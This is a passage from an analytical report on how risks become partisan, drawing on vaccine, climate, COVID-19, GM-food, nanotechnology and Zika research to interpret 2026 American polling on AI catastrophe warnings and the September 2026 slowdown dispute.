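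The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn* (2025) describes a survey of 1,637 American adults that ended four days before the vote. Ninety percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans, including independents who lean towards either party, said they would be likely to recommend the vaccine for a newborn in their household. That is a 25-point party gap on a vaccine that had caused no real conflict for decades.

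It isn't clear how much of the gap is new, or whether Trump's remarks contributed to it. The parties also differed over childhood vaccines in general. Axios' *Vaccine divide helps Trump overturn accepted policies* (2025) cites a Pew survey in which 71 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans had high confidence that the recommended schedule is safe. KFF's *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2025) describes a survey in which only 9 percent of parents said they had skipped or delayed the shot, about the same as in 2023.

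Many Republicans also seem to object to compulsion more than to vaccines. In a September 2025 poll for Senate Republicans, reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2025), half of Republicans backed Florida's plan to end all vaccine mandates, compared with 17 percent of Democrats. Yet 60 percent of Republicans agreed that the benefits of childhood vaccines far outweigh the risks, so at least a tenth of Republicans must have held both opinions.

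In an Axios-Ipsos poll, the share of Democrats who said parents should follow the recommended schedule also fell, from 94 percent in March 2025 to 85 percent in October. Axios suggests that Democrats had begun to mistrust an administration run by the other party.

### Climate change and the other party's leaders

The clearest early trigger for the American climate dispute was the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that would have limited the country's greenhouse gas emissions. The Clinton administration campaigned for it in late 1997. *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate About Global Warming on American Public Opinion* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) compared surveys from before and after the campaign. National opinion hardly changed, but the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans widened.

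Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Democratic politicians did more than Republican politicians to make Republican voters sceptical of climate change. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014, and used software to track what each party's leaders said in the news. Scepticism, including among Republicans, was linked to what these leaders said, especially the Democrats. On their account, Republicans kept hearing about climate change from Democrats, came to see it as a Democratic cause, and turned against it.

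Trends over time can't establish on their own that Democrats' statements made Republicans more doubtful about climate change. Democrats probably talk about the climate most when a climate bill is before Congress, and the bill itself could make Republicans more doubtful. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment in which they showed party cues to 3,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. The results support their explanation, although reading one message in a survey is very different from following the news for twenty years.

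Many activists and scholars blame the fossil fuel industry and conservative think tanks for the partisan divide over climate change. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula reply that there is little evidence that misinformation from these groups directly reached or influenced the public. Even if they are right, the industry could have persuaded Republican politicians, whose voters then followed them.

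Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compares two doubts that are more common among American conservatives than liberals. Conservatives who take in more political news are more doubtful about climate change, but not about evolution. That suggests politicians and the media created much of the doubt about climate change, while doubt about evolution comes from somewhere else, most likely religion. A question can evidently become tied to identity without party leaders, though it may need the influence of a church.

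Merkley and Stecula's result suggests that if most of the politicians who warn the public about AI come from one party, they could put off the other party's voters even if that party's leaders say nothing.

### COVID-19 in the United States and Canada

Opinion on COVID-19 divided within weeks, much faster than opinion on climate, which took decades. In *Elusive Consensus*, Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020) collected tweets about the virus by members of Congress from January to March 2020. They trained a model to guess the author's party from a tweet's text and date, and used its accuracy to measure how differently the two parties were talking. Democrats wrote about the virus more often and stressed the threat to public health and workers, while Republicans wrote more about China and businesses.

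The difference was greatest in mid-February, about a month before the first state ordered its residents to stay at home. So party leaders had begun to disagree before the costly policies that people would later fight over, perhaps because each side already had a story about China, business and government that it could apply to the virus.

For *Political identity and risk politics* (2024), Raile, Haines and colleagues surveyed the public in April and September 2020, mostly in a single state. Democrats saw COVID-19 as the main threat throughout. Republicans quickly became more concerned about threats to their freedom and the economy. People's positions tended to match the partisan news they followed, and the division mostly hardened between the two surveys. Raile and colleagues conclude that American party leaders can quickly extend their conflict to a new danger because voters already judge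 what leaders say by the leaders' party.

Republicans in these surveys may still have been judging risks carefully. A restaurant owner may have had more to fear from a lockdown than from the virus. Two people can agree on how deadly a disease is and still disagree about whether the disease or a lockdown would be worse.

Canada faced the same virus with less conflict at first. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* describes a study in which researchers read 1,260 tweets about COVID-19 that Canadian members of Parliament posted from January 1 to March 28, 2020. In these tweets, members of all three main national parties promoted distancing and handwashing about equally, and none suggested that the danger was exaggerated. Canadian voters also broadly agreed with one another.

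This is good evidence that the virus did not make partisan division inevitable. It's weaker evidence that united leaders will keep the public united, because Canadians were already less hostile to one another's parties. The agreement also didn't last. In early 2022, some Conservative politicians supported truckers who blockaded central Ottawa over vaccine mandates.

### Genetically modified food

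Genetically modified food shows that the public can disagree with scientists without splitting along party lines. In Pew Research Center surveys from 2014, 88 percent of American scientists thought it was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public. Democrats and Republicans held similar opinions, even though environmental groups campaigned against the food and several states argued over whether to label it.

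Genetically modified crops caused bitter conflict in France and several other European countries, but little in the United States. This is probably partly because neither major American party made opposition to the crops part of its programme. Suspicion of the crops also appealed to people on both sides, including environmentalists and conservatives who preferred natural food.

Another reason genetically modified food did not become a party issue is that most Americans weren't thinking about it. Kahan and colleagues cite research finding that about 75 percent of the products on American supermarket shelves contain modified ingredients and that shoppers don't realise this. People have little reason to fight over something they don't know they are eating. This makes modified food a weak precedent for AI, which is in the news every day and used by many people at work.

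### Experiments that create a division

Historical comparisons always leave other explanations open, so researchers have tried to divide people deliberately. Kahan's team began with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a survey of about 1,850 Americans in December 2006. About 81 percent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, but 89 percent gave an opinion on it. Nearly equal shares of Republicans (55 percent) and Democrats (54 percent) thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

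Before giving their opinions, 350 of the participants read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothes and better treatments for disease, and another on possible harms, such as breathing in the particles. The table gives average scores on a four-point scale, where a higher score means a more favourable view.

| | Read nothing | Read both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
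| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |

The paragraphs had no overall effect, but they moved opposing groups in opposite directions. Liberals were slightly more favorable to nanotechnology than conservatives before reading them and slightly less favorable afterward. Kahan attributes this result to people's existing attitudes to technology.

The changes were tiny, however, and individualists ended up about a fifth of a point more favourable than communitarians. The table compares people on one scale at a time, so the difference between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians was probably larger, but most people are not at those extremes.

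The researchers also expected the division to spread. In the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*, one of them, John Gastil, says it is "fair to anticipate" that opinion may split as it did over nuclear power and climate change once the technology becomes better known. But a decade later, Kahan listed nanotechnology among the subjects that no sizeable American group was upset about. People were evidently ready to divide over it, but no politician or campaign gave them much reason to. Existing attitudes to technology may therefore not be enough to split the public over AI.

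In the same survey, people who knew most about nanotechnology liked it best. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* argues that this is because people who already like technology are the ones who read about it. Many commentators had assumed the reverse and expected the public to warm to nanotechnology as they learned more. Polls showing that heavy users of AI worry less about it could mislead in the same way.

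The experiment on Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe birth defects, was closer to how politics works. In April and May 2016, Kahan, Kathleen Hall Jamieson and two colleagues gave 2,400 American adults one of three news stories, all containing the same CDC advice about pregnancy and sex. One story was only about public health. Another opened with a warning from an invented environmental group, Save Our Planet, that global warming would spread the virus. The third opened with another invented group, Protect America's Borders, blaming illegal immigrants.

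After the health story, egalitarian communitarians were more worried about Zika than hierarchical individualists by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate difference. After the climate story, the difference was 0.75. After the immigration story, hierarchical individualists were more worried by about 0.2.

The gap grew because hierarchical individualists were less worried after the climate story than after the health story, while egalitarian communitarians were exactly as worried after both. Campaigners who tie a new danger to climate change may hope to draw on the concern people already feel, but in this experiment the link did not increase worry even on their own side.

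The experiment can't show that readers were protecting their identities. Each political link came from an advocacy group with an obvious agenda, so readers may just have distrusted the source. The two cultural groups also differed after the plain health story, although national surveys at the time had found no meaningful political differences over Zika. The political stories therefore changed a division that already existed in this sample.

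The stories did not change people's support for policies such as funding a vaccine. Nearly everyone already wanted action, which left little room for an effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Framing by Political Advocacy Groups May Jeopardize Public Understanding of Zika* reports that the researchers urged health agencies to get information out quickly, while most people's opinions are still unformed.

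### When a party leader disagrees with the argument

The histories suggest that party leaders are very powerful, and some experiments support this. Geoffrey Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, showed liberal and conservative students either a generous welfare plan or a harsh one. When he told them which party supported the plan, they followed their party, and the contents of the plan made almost no difference. Stephen Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, found that people became less supportive of a policy when the other party's leader backed it, while backing from their own leader did little to attract them. That finding fits Merkley and Stecula's account of climate change.

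In *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues*, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether arguments still persuade voters whose party leader takes the opposite side. Their 4,531 American participants considered 24 policy issues. Some read an argument with evidence for one side, some learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side, and some got both.

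Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of Republicans support a policy. A good argument alone raises support to 55 percent, and news that Trump opposes the policy alone lowers it to 42. If loyalty made people ignore the argument, support among those who received both would be about 42 percent. If they weighed the two separately, the argument would still add its 5 points and support would be 47 percent.

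The leader's position often affected participants more than the argument did, but there was no sign that it made the argument meaningfully less persuasive. This result held across different policies and kinds of people. It is a serious problem for the stronger versions of identity-protective cognition, which imply that people resist evidence once it threatens their side. A large, varied set of policies is also better evidence than Cohen's single example.

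The study's findings are still compatible with a great deal of polarization. In the invented example, support ends up lower than it started, even though people listened to the argument. Participants also had to read the argument, which voters at home can ignore. Most of the 24 issues were about what government should do, and people may be more defensive about a factual claim that has come to signal group membership. AI catastrophe warnings may or may not become that kind of claim.

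If warnings of AI catastrophe don't become a party issue, a sound argument about AI can probably still persuade the people it reaches, even after their leader has dismissed the danger.

### A checklist for AI

The questions in this table separated most of the risks that divided people from those that didn't.

| Question | Where people divided | Where they mostly didn't | What to look for with AI |
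|---|---|---|---|
| Do party leaders disagree about whether the danger is real? | Climate change; COVID-19 in the United States | COVID-19 in Canada in early 2020 | Presidents and congressional leaders dismissing or endorsing catastrophe warnings, as distinct from arguing over regulation |
| Do the warnings come mainly from one party? | Climate change | COVID-19 in Canada in early 2020 | Which party's politicians the news quotes when it covers the danger |
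| Are elected politicians fighting in public over a costly policy? | HPV vaccine mandates; the Kyoto treaty | Hepatitis B vaccine, while health boards decided | A battle in Congress over a pause, or technical rules from an agency |
| Have campaigners tied the danger to an older dispute? | HPV and sexual morals; Zika and climate or immigration | Genetically modified food | Warnings that come packaged with arguments about climate, immigration or free speech |
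| Do people first hear of it from partisan sources? | HPV vaccine | Hepatitis B vaccine before 2025 | Whether people learn about the danger from political shows, or from colleagues and their own use of AI |

Some of these questions deserve more weight than others. The evidence is strongest for the effect of disagreement between party leaders, and it comes from surveys, news coverage and experiments. There is also experimental evidence that tying a danger to an older dispute matters, though it comes mainly from one study of Zika. The evidence on how people first hear of a danger comes largely from a comparison of two vaccines. A public fight over policy probably increases partisan division, but leaders split over COVID-19 before there was such a fight.

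A small party gap in today's polls is also weak evidence that the gap will be small next year, as the hepatitis B vaccine shows. Pollsters could get an early warning by asking respondents how closely they follow politics. If the party gap on AI catastrophe starts to widen among people who follow politics closely but not among others, the parties' positions are probably beginning to spread.

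## Party differences in American opinion on AI danger

Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do, and on several questions from 2026 the gap is a little over 20 percentage points. But many Republicans are worried too, and most of them think the government has done too little to regulate the technology. In September 2026, President Trump called AI catastrophe warnings a hoax, the sort of elite cue that could widen the gap and make it last. The gap has probably widened since the spring, but the evidence for this is weak, and Trump's post may not be the reason. These polls are all American, and parties elsewhere may divide differently or not at all.

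### Republicans used to worry more

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, but the gap had closed by June 2025. Research on cultural worldviews would have suggested less concern among Republicans, because hierarchical individualists, who lean Republican, tend to worry least about technological risks.

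A simple explanation is that people are more suspicious of a new technology when the other party runs the government. Joe Biden was president in 2021 and 2023, and Trump had been back in office for five months by June 2025. Democrats' falling confidence in the childhood vaccine schedule under Trump may be a similar case. If this explanation is right, today's gap would narrow or even reverse under a Democratic president.

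Three surveys can't establish that, and much else happened over those years, including the arrival of ChatGPT. In addition, Pew's question is about daily life, so someone who is "more concerned than excited" may be thinking of her job or her son's homework, and may never have considered whether AI could kill anyone.

### Danger to humanity

By September 2026, most Americans took the possibility of AI catastrophe seriously. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned, while 25 percent were unconcerned. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified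 of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most people also thought AI could destroy humanity.

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. In a September 18–21 poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans did so.

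Comparing only the strongest answer can make the parties look further apart than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another 35 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans called the risks somewhat serious. Then 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans would see at least a somewhat serious risk, a gap of only 9 points. Both gaps would be correct, but the one in the strongest answer would suggest a partisan fight even though large majorities of both parties saw a serious risk.

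"The risks of AI" also covers much more than catastrophe, and even people who fear for humanity may have different dangers in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Most people therefore worry less about AI escaping human control than about humans misusing it, and this may affect how they receive warnings about loss of control more than their party does.

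### The pace of development

AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. The margin of error on this 22-point gap is about 6 points, so the true gap is probably between 16 and 28 points.

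This gap is large, but majorities in both parties, one big and one small, thought AI was developing too fast. Only 8 percent of all adults thought it was developing too slowly. Most people who didn't want it to slow down thought the pace was about right, and some had other complaints. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI could make people lazy and weaken their personal connections, but that its speed didn't bother her. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also quotes a Minnesota truck driver who brought up the film *Terminator* but worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

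About eight in ten adults, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This is the AP-NORC item closest to the concern in catastrophe warnings, but it is easy to agree with because hardly anyone argues for letting AI out of human control. People who support the goal can still disagree about whether human control is at risk.

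A Quinnipiac poll found that 86 percent of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Support that high leaves little room for partisan division. If about 40 percent of adults are Republicans or lean Republican, at least 65 percent of them must support the standards, even if every adult outside that group does too.

### Regulation and data centres

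The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has the best evidence on whether the parties are moving apart, because it asked the same questions twice. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March and 1,320 surveyed in June and July, nearly all of whom took part both times.

| Percentage who said this | Democrats, Feb–Mar | Republicans, Feb–Mar | Gap | Democrats, Jun–Jul | Republicans, Jun–Jul | Gap |
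|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 53 | 24 | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57 | 39 | 18 | 69 | 54 | 15 |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 45 | 38 | 7 | 41 | 36 | 5 |

None of the gaps grew, so the parties were divided over regulation but did not polarize between these surveys. However, the surveys were too small to detect a modest change. The margin of error on the change in the regulation gap is about 10 points if the two surveys are treated as separate samples, so the real gap could have grown by several points without showing up.

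Opinion on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, changed the most. In four months, opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, even though Trump strongly favoured building them. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that by September, Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community by 52 percent to 18. Even the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were opposed, by 42 percent to 25. Another September poll, cited in Stan's *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (2026), put Republican opposition to data centres at 47 percent.

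So party leaders do not control everything their voters think about AI. But voters are unusually hard to sway on data centres, since they can see the building and fear for their electricity bills. The respondents who opposed one cited its use of water and land, local disruption and utility costs, as well as a general distrust of AI. A warning about extinction is much more abstract. Most people have no experience to check a president's claims about it against, so his influence could easily be greater.

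The regulation question has a different weakness. Trump was president when Annenberg asked whether "the government" had done enough, so some Democrats may simply have been criticising him. Another question in the spring survey gives an idea of how strong this tendency is. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought Kamala Harris, the Democrat Trump beat in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better. The gap was 65 points on this question, which named both politicians, compared with 24 on the regulation question, which named neither.

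Even so, 65 points was the smallest gap on any of the eight policies in that survey. On immigration, inflation and the economy, the gaps were 75 or 76 points. Twenty-two percent of people in each party thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI, but only 6 or 7 percent thought so about immigration. In early 2026, then, many Americans did not yet know what position a Democrat or a Republican was expected to take on AI. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, said the public was waiting to see what politicians would do.

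### Older disputes and other divisions

In June and July, Annenberg also asked what effect AI would have on six areas over the next ten years. The table gives the percentage in each party who expected a negative effect.

| Area | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 58 | 37 | 21 |
| Jobs | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| Education | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| Accuracy of online news | 57 | 45 | 12 |
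| Privacy and data security | 74 | 65 | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66 | 57 | 9 |

The gap is widest on the environment, which the parties have fought over for decades, and narrowest on privacy and children, which have mostly not been partisan issues. This fits the idea that people judge a new technology partly by the older dispute it resembles. So does the Zika experiment, in which linking the virus to global warming widened the division over it. Campaigners who put extinction and data centres' carbon emissions in the same leaflet may therefore create a party gap over extinction that the warning would not have produced by itself.

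Familiarity with AI can't explain the party gaps, because Democrats and Republicans used AI about equally often in June and July. In each party, about a fifth said they had not used it in the past month (20 percent of Democrats and 19 percent of Republicans). Across the public as a whole, though, opinion varied widely with use. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected its overall effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. Opinion also varied with age, with 47 percent of adults under 30 expecting a negative effect, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over. The parties were only 5 points apart on the same question.

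Party is therefore a fairly poor guide to whether Americans expect AI to turn out badly overall, but a better guide to what they want the government to do about it. People's expectations also go together with their views on policy, and probably affect them. In the spring survey, 83 percent of those who expected AI's effect to be very negative thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 43 percent of those who expected a very positive effect.

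### Competition with China

Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to say the government should give high priority to competing with countries such as China. They also cared more about using AI to grow the economy, while Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm. Slightly fewer than half of all adults thought competing with China was highly important.

Annenberg's spring survey suggests that Democrats and Republicans don't disagree much about how AI will affect American competition with China. 47 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans expected a negative effect. Hardly anyone in either party expected a positive one, and about three in ten were unsure. Republicans seem to care more about winning the competition, but they don't seem any more confident that AI will help the country win it.

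The party gap on AI's pace may exist partly because some Republicans who think fast development is dangerous fear losing to China more, and so don't call it "too fast". Opponents of a slowdown also used China as their main argument in Congress. Fox News' *AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails* (2026) describes lawmakers divided between slowing AI and keeping ahead of China, and quotes the complaint that "China's going to eat our lunch".

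### Trust in the parties and the companies

Neither party has won the trust of most Americans on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on the subject, 21 percent trusted the Republican Party more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of each party's supporters said their party would do the better job.

Other polls show small leads in different directions. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) describes a September New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on AI, the only good news for Republicans in that poll. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found a small Democratic lead in early October. A change of pollster could easily produce differences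 this small.

The public trusts the AI companies even less. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Since 73 percent were concerned about human survival, at least 47 percent must have both distrusted these leaders and worried about a danger that some of them describe.

Distrust of AI companies can make people either less or more worried about AI, because the companies giving the warnings also make the product. Someone who doubts a company's honesty has a reason to discount its warnings, but she also has a reason to think its product is dangerous, since she wouldn't trust the company to build it carefully. Distrust of a health agency doesn't give people a similar reason to fear a virus, because the agency didn't make the virus.

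*'I'm not buying it'* (2026), an article on the left-leaning news site Raw Story, reports that some Republicans in Congress seemed to trust AI but distrusted the largest AI companies, and dismissed the warnings as a grab for money. This could be identity protection or an honest judgement about the companies' motives. A politician who would believe the same warning from a source with nothing to sell is probably making an honest judgement about those motives.

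### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. An Anthropic employee had resigned over safety a few days earlier. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also warned about AI, and Altman suggested that his company might delay selling shares to the public to concentrate on safety. Rubin (2026) gathers these reports in an opinion column, *Republicans Are Paralyzed on AI, Met With Boos, and Slipping in Polls*.

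Trump responded on Monday in a social media post. He called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026). He added that a "High IQ" president was all the protection the country needed. Trump also blamed the Democrats for the backlash against AI, Stan reports.

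This last accusation may matter most for the theory. A president who says that a danger is exaggerated gives his voters an opinion about the danger. When he says that the other party invented it, he also tells them what kind of person believes in it, and a person's answer to a factual question starts to signal which group they belong to.

Many Republican politicians refused to go along, however. The news channel MS NOW found more than a dozen Republican lawmakers who took the risks seriously. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) relays its report:

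- Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said "It's not a hoax" and suggested that anyone telling Trump otherwise should look at what Anthropic and other companies had seen.
- Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America".
- Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana raised "the Terminator risk", that AI systems might become something like an independent species without human values.
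- Representatives Ralph Norman and Jeff Van Drew, who usually stay close to Trump, also disagreed with him on the record.

Tillis was not running for re-election, so he had little to lose, but most of the others lacked that protection. The group was a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and those who agreed with Trump may have been less eager to talk to a channel with a mostly liberal audience. Still, the group departed from the usual pattern, in which a party's members repeat their president's position or keep quiet.

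House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump by narrowing the hoax to the claim that everyone would be dead within ten years. He also suggested that the alarm was connected to the election, which was 49 days away. Johnson's version lets Republican voters take AI danger seriously without contradicting the president, as long as they don't accept the most extreme forecasts. They would still have to reject many AI catastrophe warnings, including one from a senior Anthropic researcher who had just estimated about a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade.

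Republicans had disagreed over AI rules well before this. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) describes a dispute in March over how far technology companies should be legally responsible for harm to children, with Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri calling for a ban on AI chatbots for minors. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had also proposed a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI systems. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reports that Trump also disagreed with many of his party's candidates in the autumn.

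Congress did very little about the dispute. The House passed a bill on data centres' electricity costs that week and then left Washington until after the election. Basu had already judged agreement on federal AI regulation almost unimaginable in 2026.

### Did the dispute widen the gap?

Trump's post is close to a natural test of whether voters follow elite cues. If Republican voters take their view of AI danger from him, they should have become less worried after September 14, and the gap between the parties should have grown.

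On the face of it, the party gap grew. When YouGov asked whether AI was developing too fast, the gap was 9 points in May 2026 and 5 points in early June. AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points in late September. If the two pollsters' figures were comparable, the gap would have at least doubled in four months.

The YouGov and AP-NORC polls are not very comparable. YouGov surveys volunteers from its online panel, while AP-NORC draws its panel from a random sample of American households. The wording of the questions may also have affected the results. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers about AI's pace, and polls that encourage "not sure" answers usually find smaller gaps between the parties.

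Two polls on Trump's handling of AI show how differences in the share of people without an opinion can mislead. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 percent of adults approved, 67 percent disapproved, and 2 percent gave no opinion. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters in November, in which 26 percent approved, 56 percent disapproved, and 18 percent gave no opinion. Disapproval was 11 points lower in the second poll, but approval among people who gave an opinion was 32 percent in both.

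Undecided people probably don't account for the whole difference on AI's pace, though. If a fifth of YouGov's respondents had said they weren't sure, but would otherwise have answered like everyone else in their party, AP-NORC's 22-point gap would have appeared as about 18 points in YouGov's poll, still well above 5 or 9. So the gap more likely than not widened between June and late September, but by an unknown amount.

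It's even harder to say what caused any widening. Amodei's essay appeared only two days before Trump's post, so every later poll measures the effect of the warnings and the dismissal together. If the warnings raised concern by 8 points in both parties, and Trump's post lowered it by 8 points among Republicans only, the gap would grow by 8 points but Republicans would be as worried as before. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's experiments on other issues would predict roughly this pattern, since they found that people still respond to arguments when their own leader takes the opposite side.

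Democrats may also have reacted against Trump, as participants in Nicholson's experiments reacted against the other party's leader. In that case, Trump's post would have widened the gap mainly by making Democrats more worried, the opposite of what he intended.

Republicans did not abandon their concerns in large numbers. Two weeks after the post, more than half of them still thought AI was moving too fast. Other attitudes hardly changed. In late September, Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Navigator Research found that AI became slightly more popular. Favourable views rose from 42 percent in September to 46 percent in early October, while unfavourable views fell from 51 to 45 percent.

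A better test would ask the same people the same questions before and after the dispute. Annenberg already has each panel member's answers from before it. If it asked them again, it could see whether Republicans who thought in July that the government had done too little about AI had since changed their minds. It would still have trouble separating Trump's influence from that of the warnings.

### Are attentive people further apart?

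If Trump's position is spreading among Republicans, the party gap should already be wider among attentive people. Annenberg could check this for attention to AI, because it asked people how much they had heard about the subject. Its published tables give results by party and by age, but don't divide each party by attention.

Democrats pay slightly more attention to AI than Republicans do. In June and July, 81 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 82 and 77 percent in the spring. Some of the gap on regulation could therefore come from Democrats having heard more about AI's problems. This is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since a 9-point difference in attention is too small to produce a 22-point difference in opinion unless attention changes people's minds almost completely and always in the same direction.

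Annenberg compared each person's answers in the two surveys and found a correlation of 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centres. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept the same relative positions. Careless answering explains some of the shortfall, but these figures suggest that many Americans have not settled on a view of AI. Good arguments or party leaders' slogans may therefore change their opinions on AI more easily than their opinions on abortion or guns.

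### Democrats and the 2028 election

Merkley and Stecula's account of climate change suggests that Republicans could turn against AI warnings because Democrats keep making them. Democrats now have good reasons to continue, since Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in late September that 71 percent of Americans preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI, and that independents were siding with Democrats on the issue.

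Some Democrats and their allies have already started attacking Republicans over AI. In her column, Rubin urged Democrats to "step up" on the threat from AI and blamed Republican inaction on Silicon Valley donors. She praised Pete Buttigieg, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, for criticising Speaker Johnson's lack of urgency. Such attacks may win votes, but each one also leads Republicans who hear it to associate worrying about AI with Democrats.

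Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 (The Economist/YouGov, 2026), so from January 2027 Democratic committee chairs will decide which AI hearings to hold and whom to invite. If reporters mostly quote those chairs when they cover AI danger, Republican voters could come to see AI warnings as partisan, much as they did climate warnings.

AI differs from climate change in ways that make a similar partisan split less likely. The heads of leading AI companies have asked governments to slow them down, which oil companies did not do. Republican senators have said publicly that the danger is real, something their party's voters have seldom heard about climate change in recent years. Republican voters have also already shown, on data centres, that they will oppose something their president wants.

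Both parties are still working together on AI legislation. In an interview published by his office, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu criticised Republicans for having no strategy on AI, but praised a draft national law from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. He objected to the draft's three-year override of state laws on AI model development, which is a disagreement about who should regulate AI rather than how dangerous it is.

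Republicans may compete for worried voters as well. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, published in the liberal magazine Salon, Galbraith (2026) argues that Vice President JD Vance has adopted a half-sceptical attitude to AI that other Republicans could copy as they look beyond Trump. Galbraith thinks Vance's scepticism is an act, but that may not matter much for public opinion, because voters will have no party line on the danger to follow if both nominees in 2028 say that AI could be dangerous.

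Whether the partisan gap widens probably depends more on Republicans than on Democrats. Democrats are likely to keep talking about AI danger because the issue is popular. If prominent Republicans talk about it too, as some did in September, warnings will keep coming from both parties. If the next Republican nominee repeats that the danger is a Democratic hoax and Republicans who disagree stop speaking out, opinion on AI will look much more like opinion on climate change, and the present gap of about 20 points could grow much larger.

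## Divisions over AI risk within parties and among technologists

People who debate AI professionally are divided over catastrophe warnings within both parties. David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, wants fewer rules, while the Republican senator Josh Hawley accuses the industry of working against ordinary people. On the left, some campaigners fear that AI could kill everyone, and others regard that fear as publicity that helps AI companies. Most voters don't seem to have taken any of these sides. But identity-protective cognition can arise in any group whose good opinion matters to its members, and in a small professional community a person's friends, employer and funders may all belong to the same group.

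### The main camps

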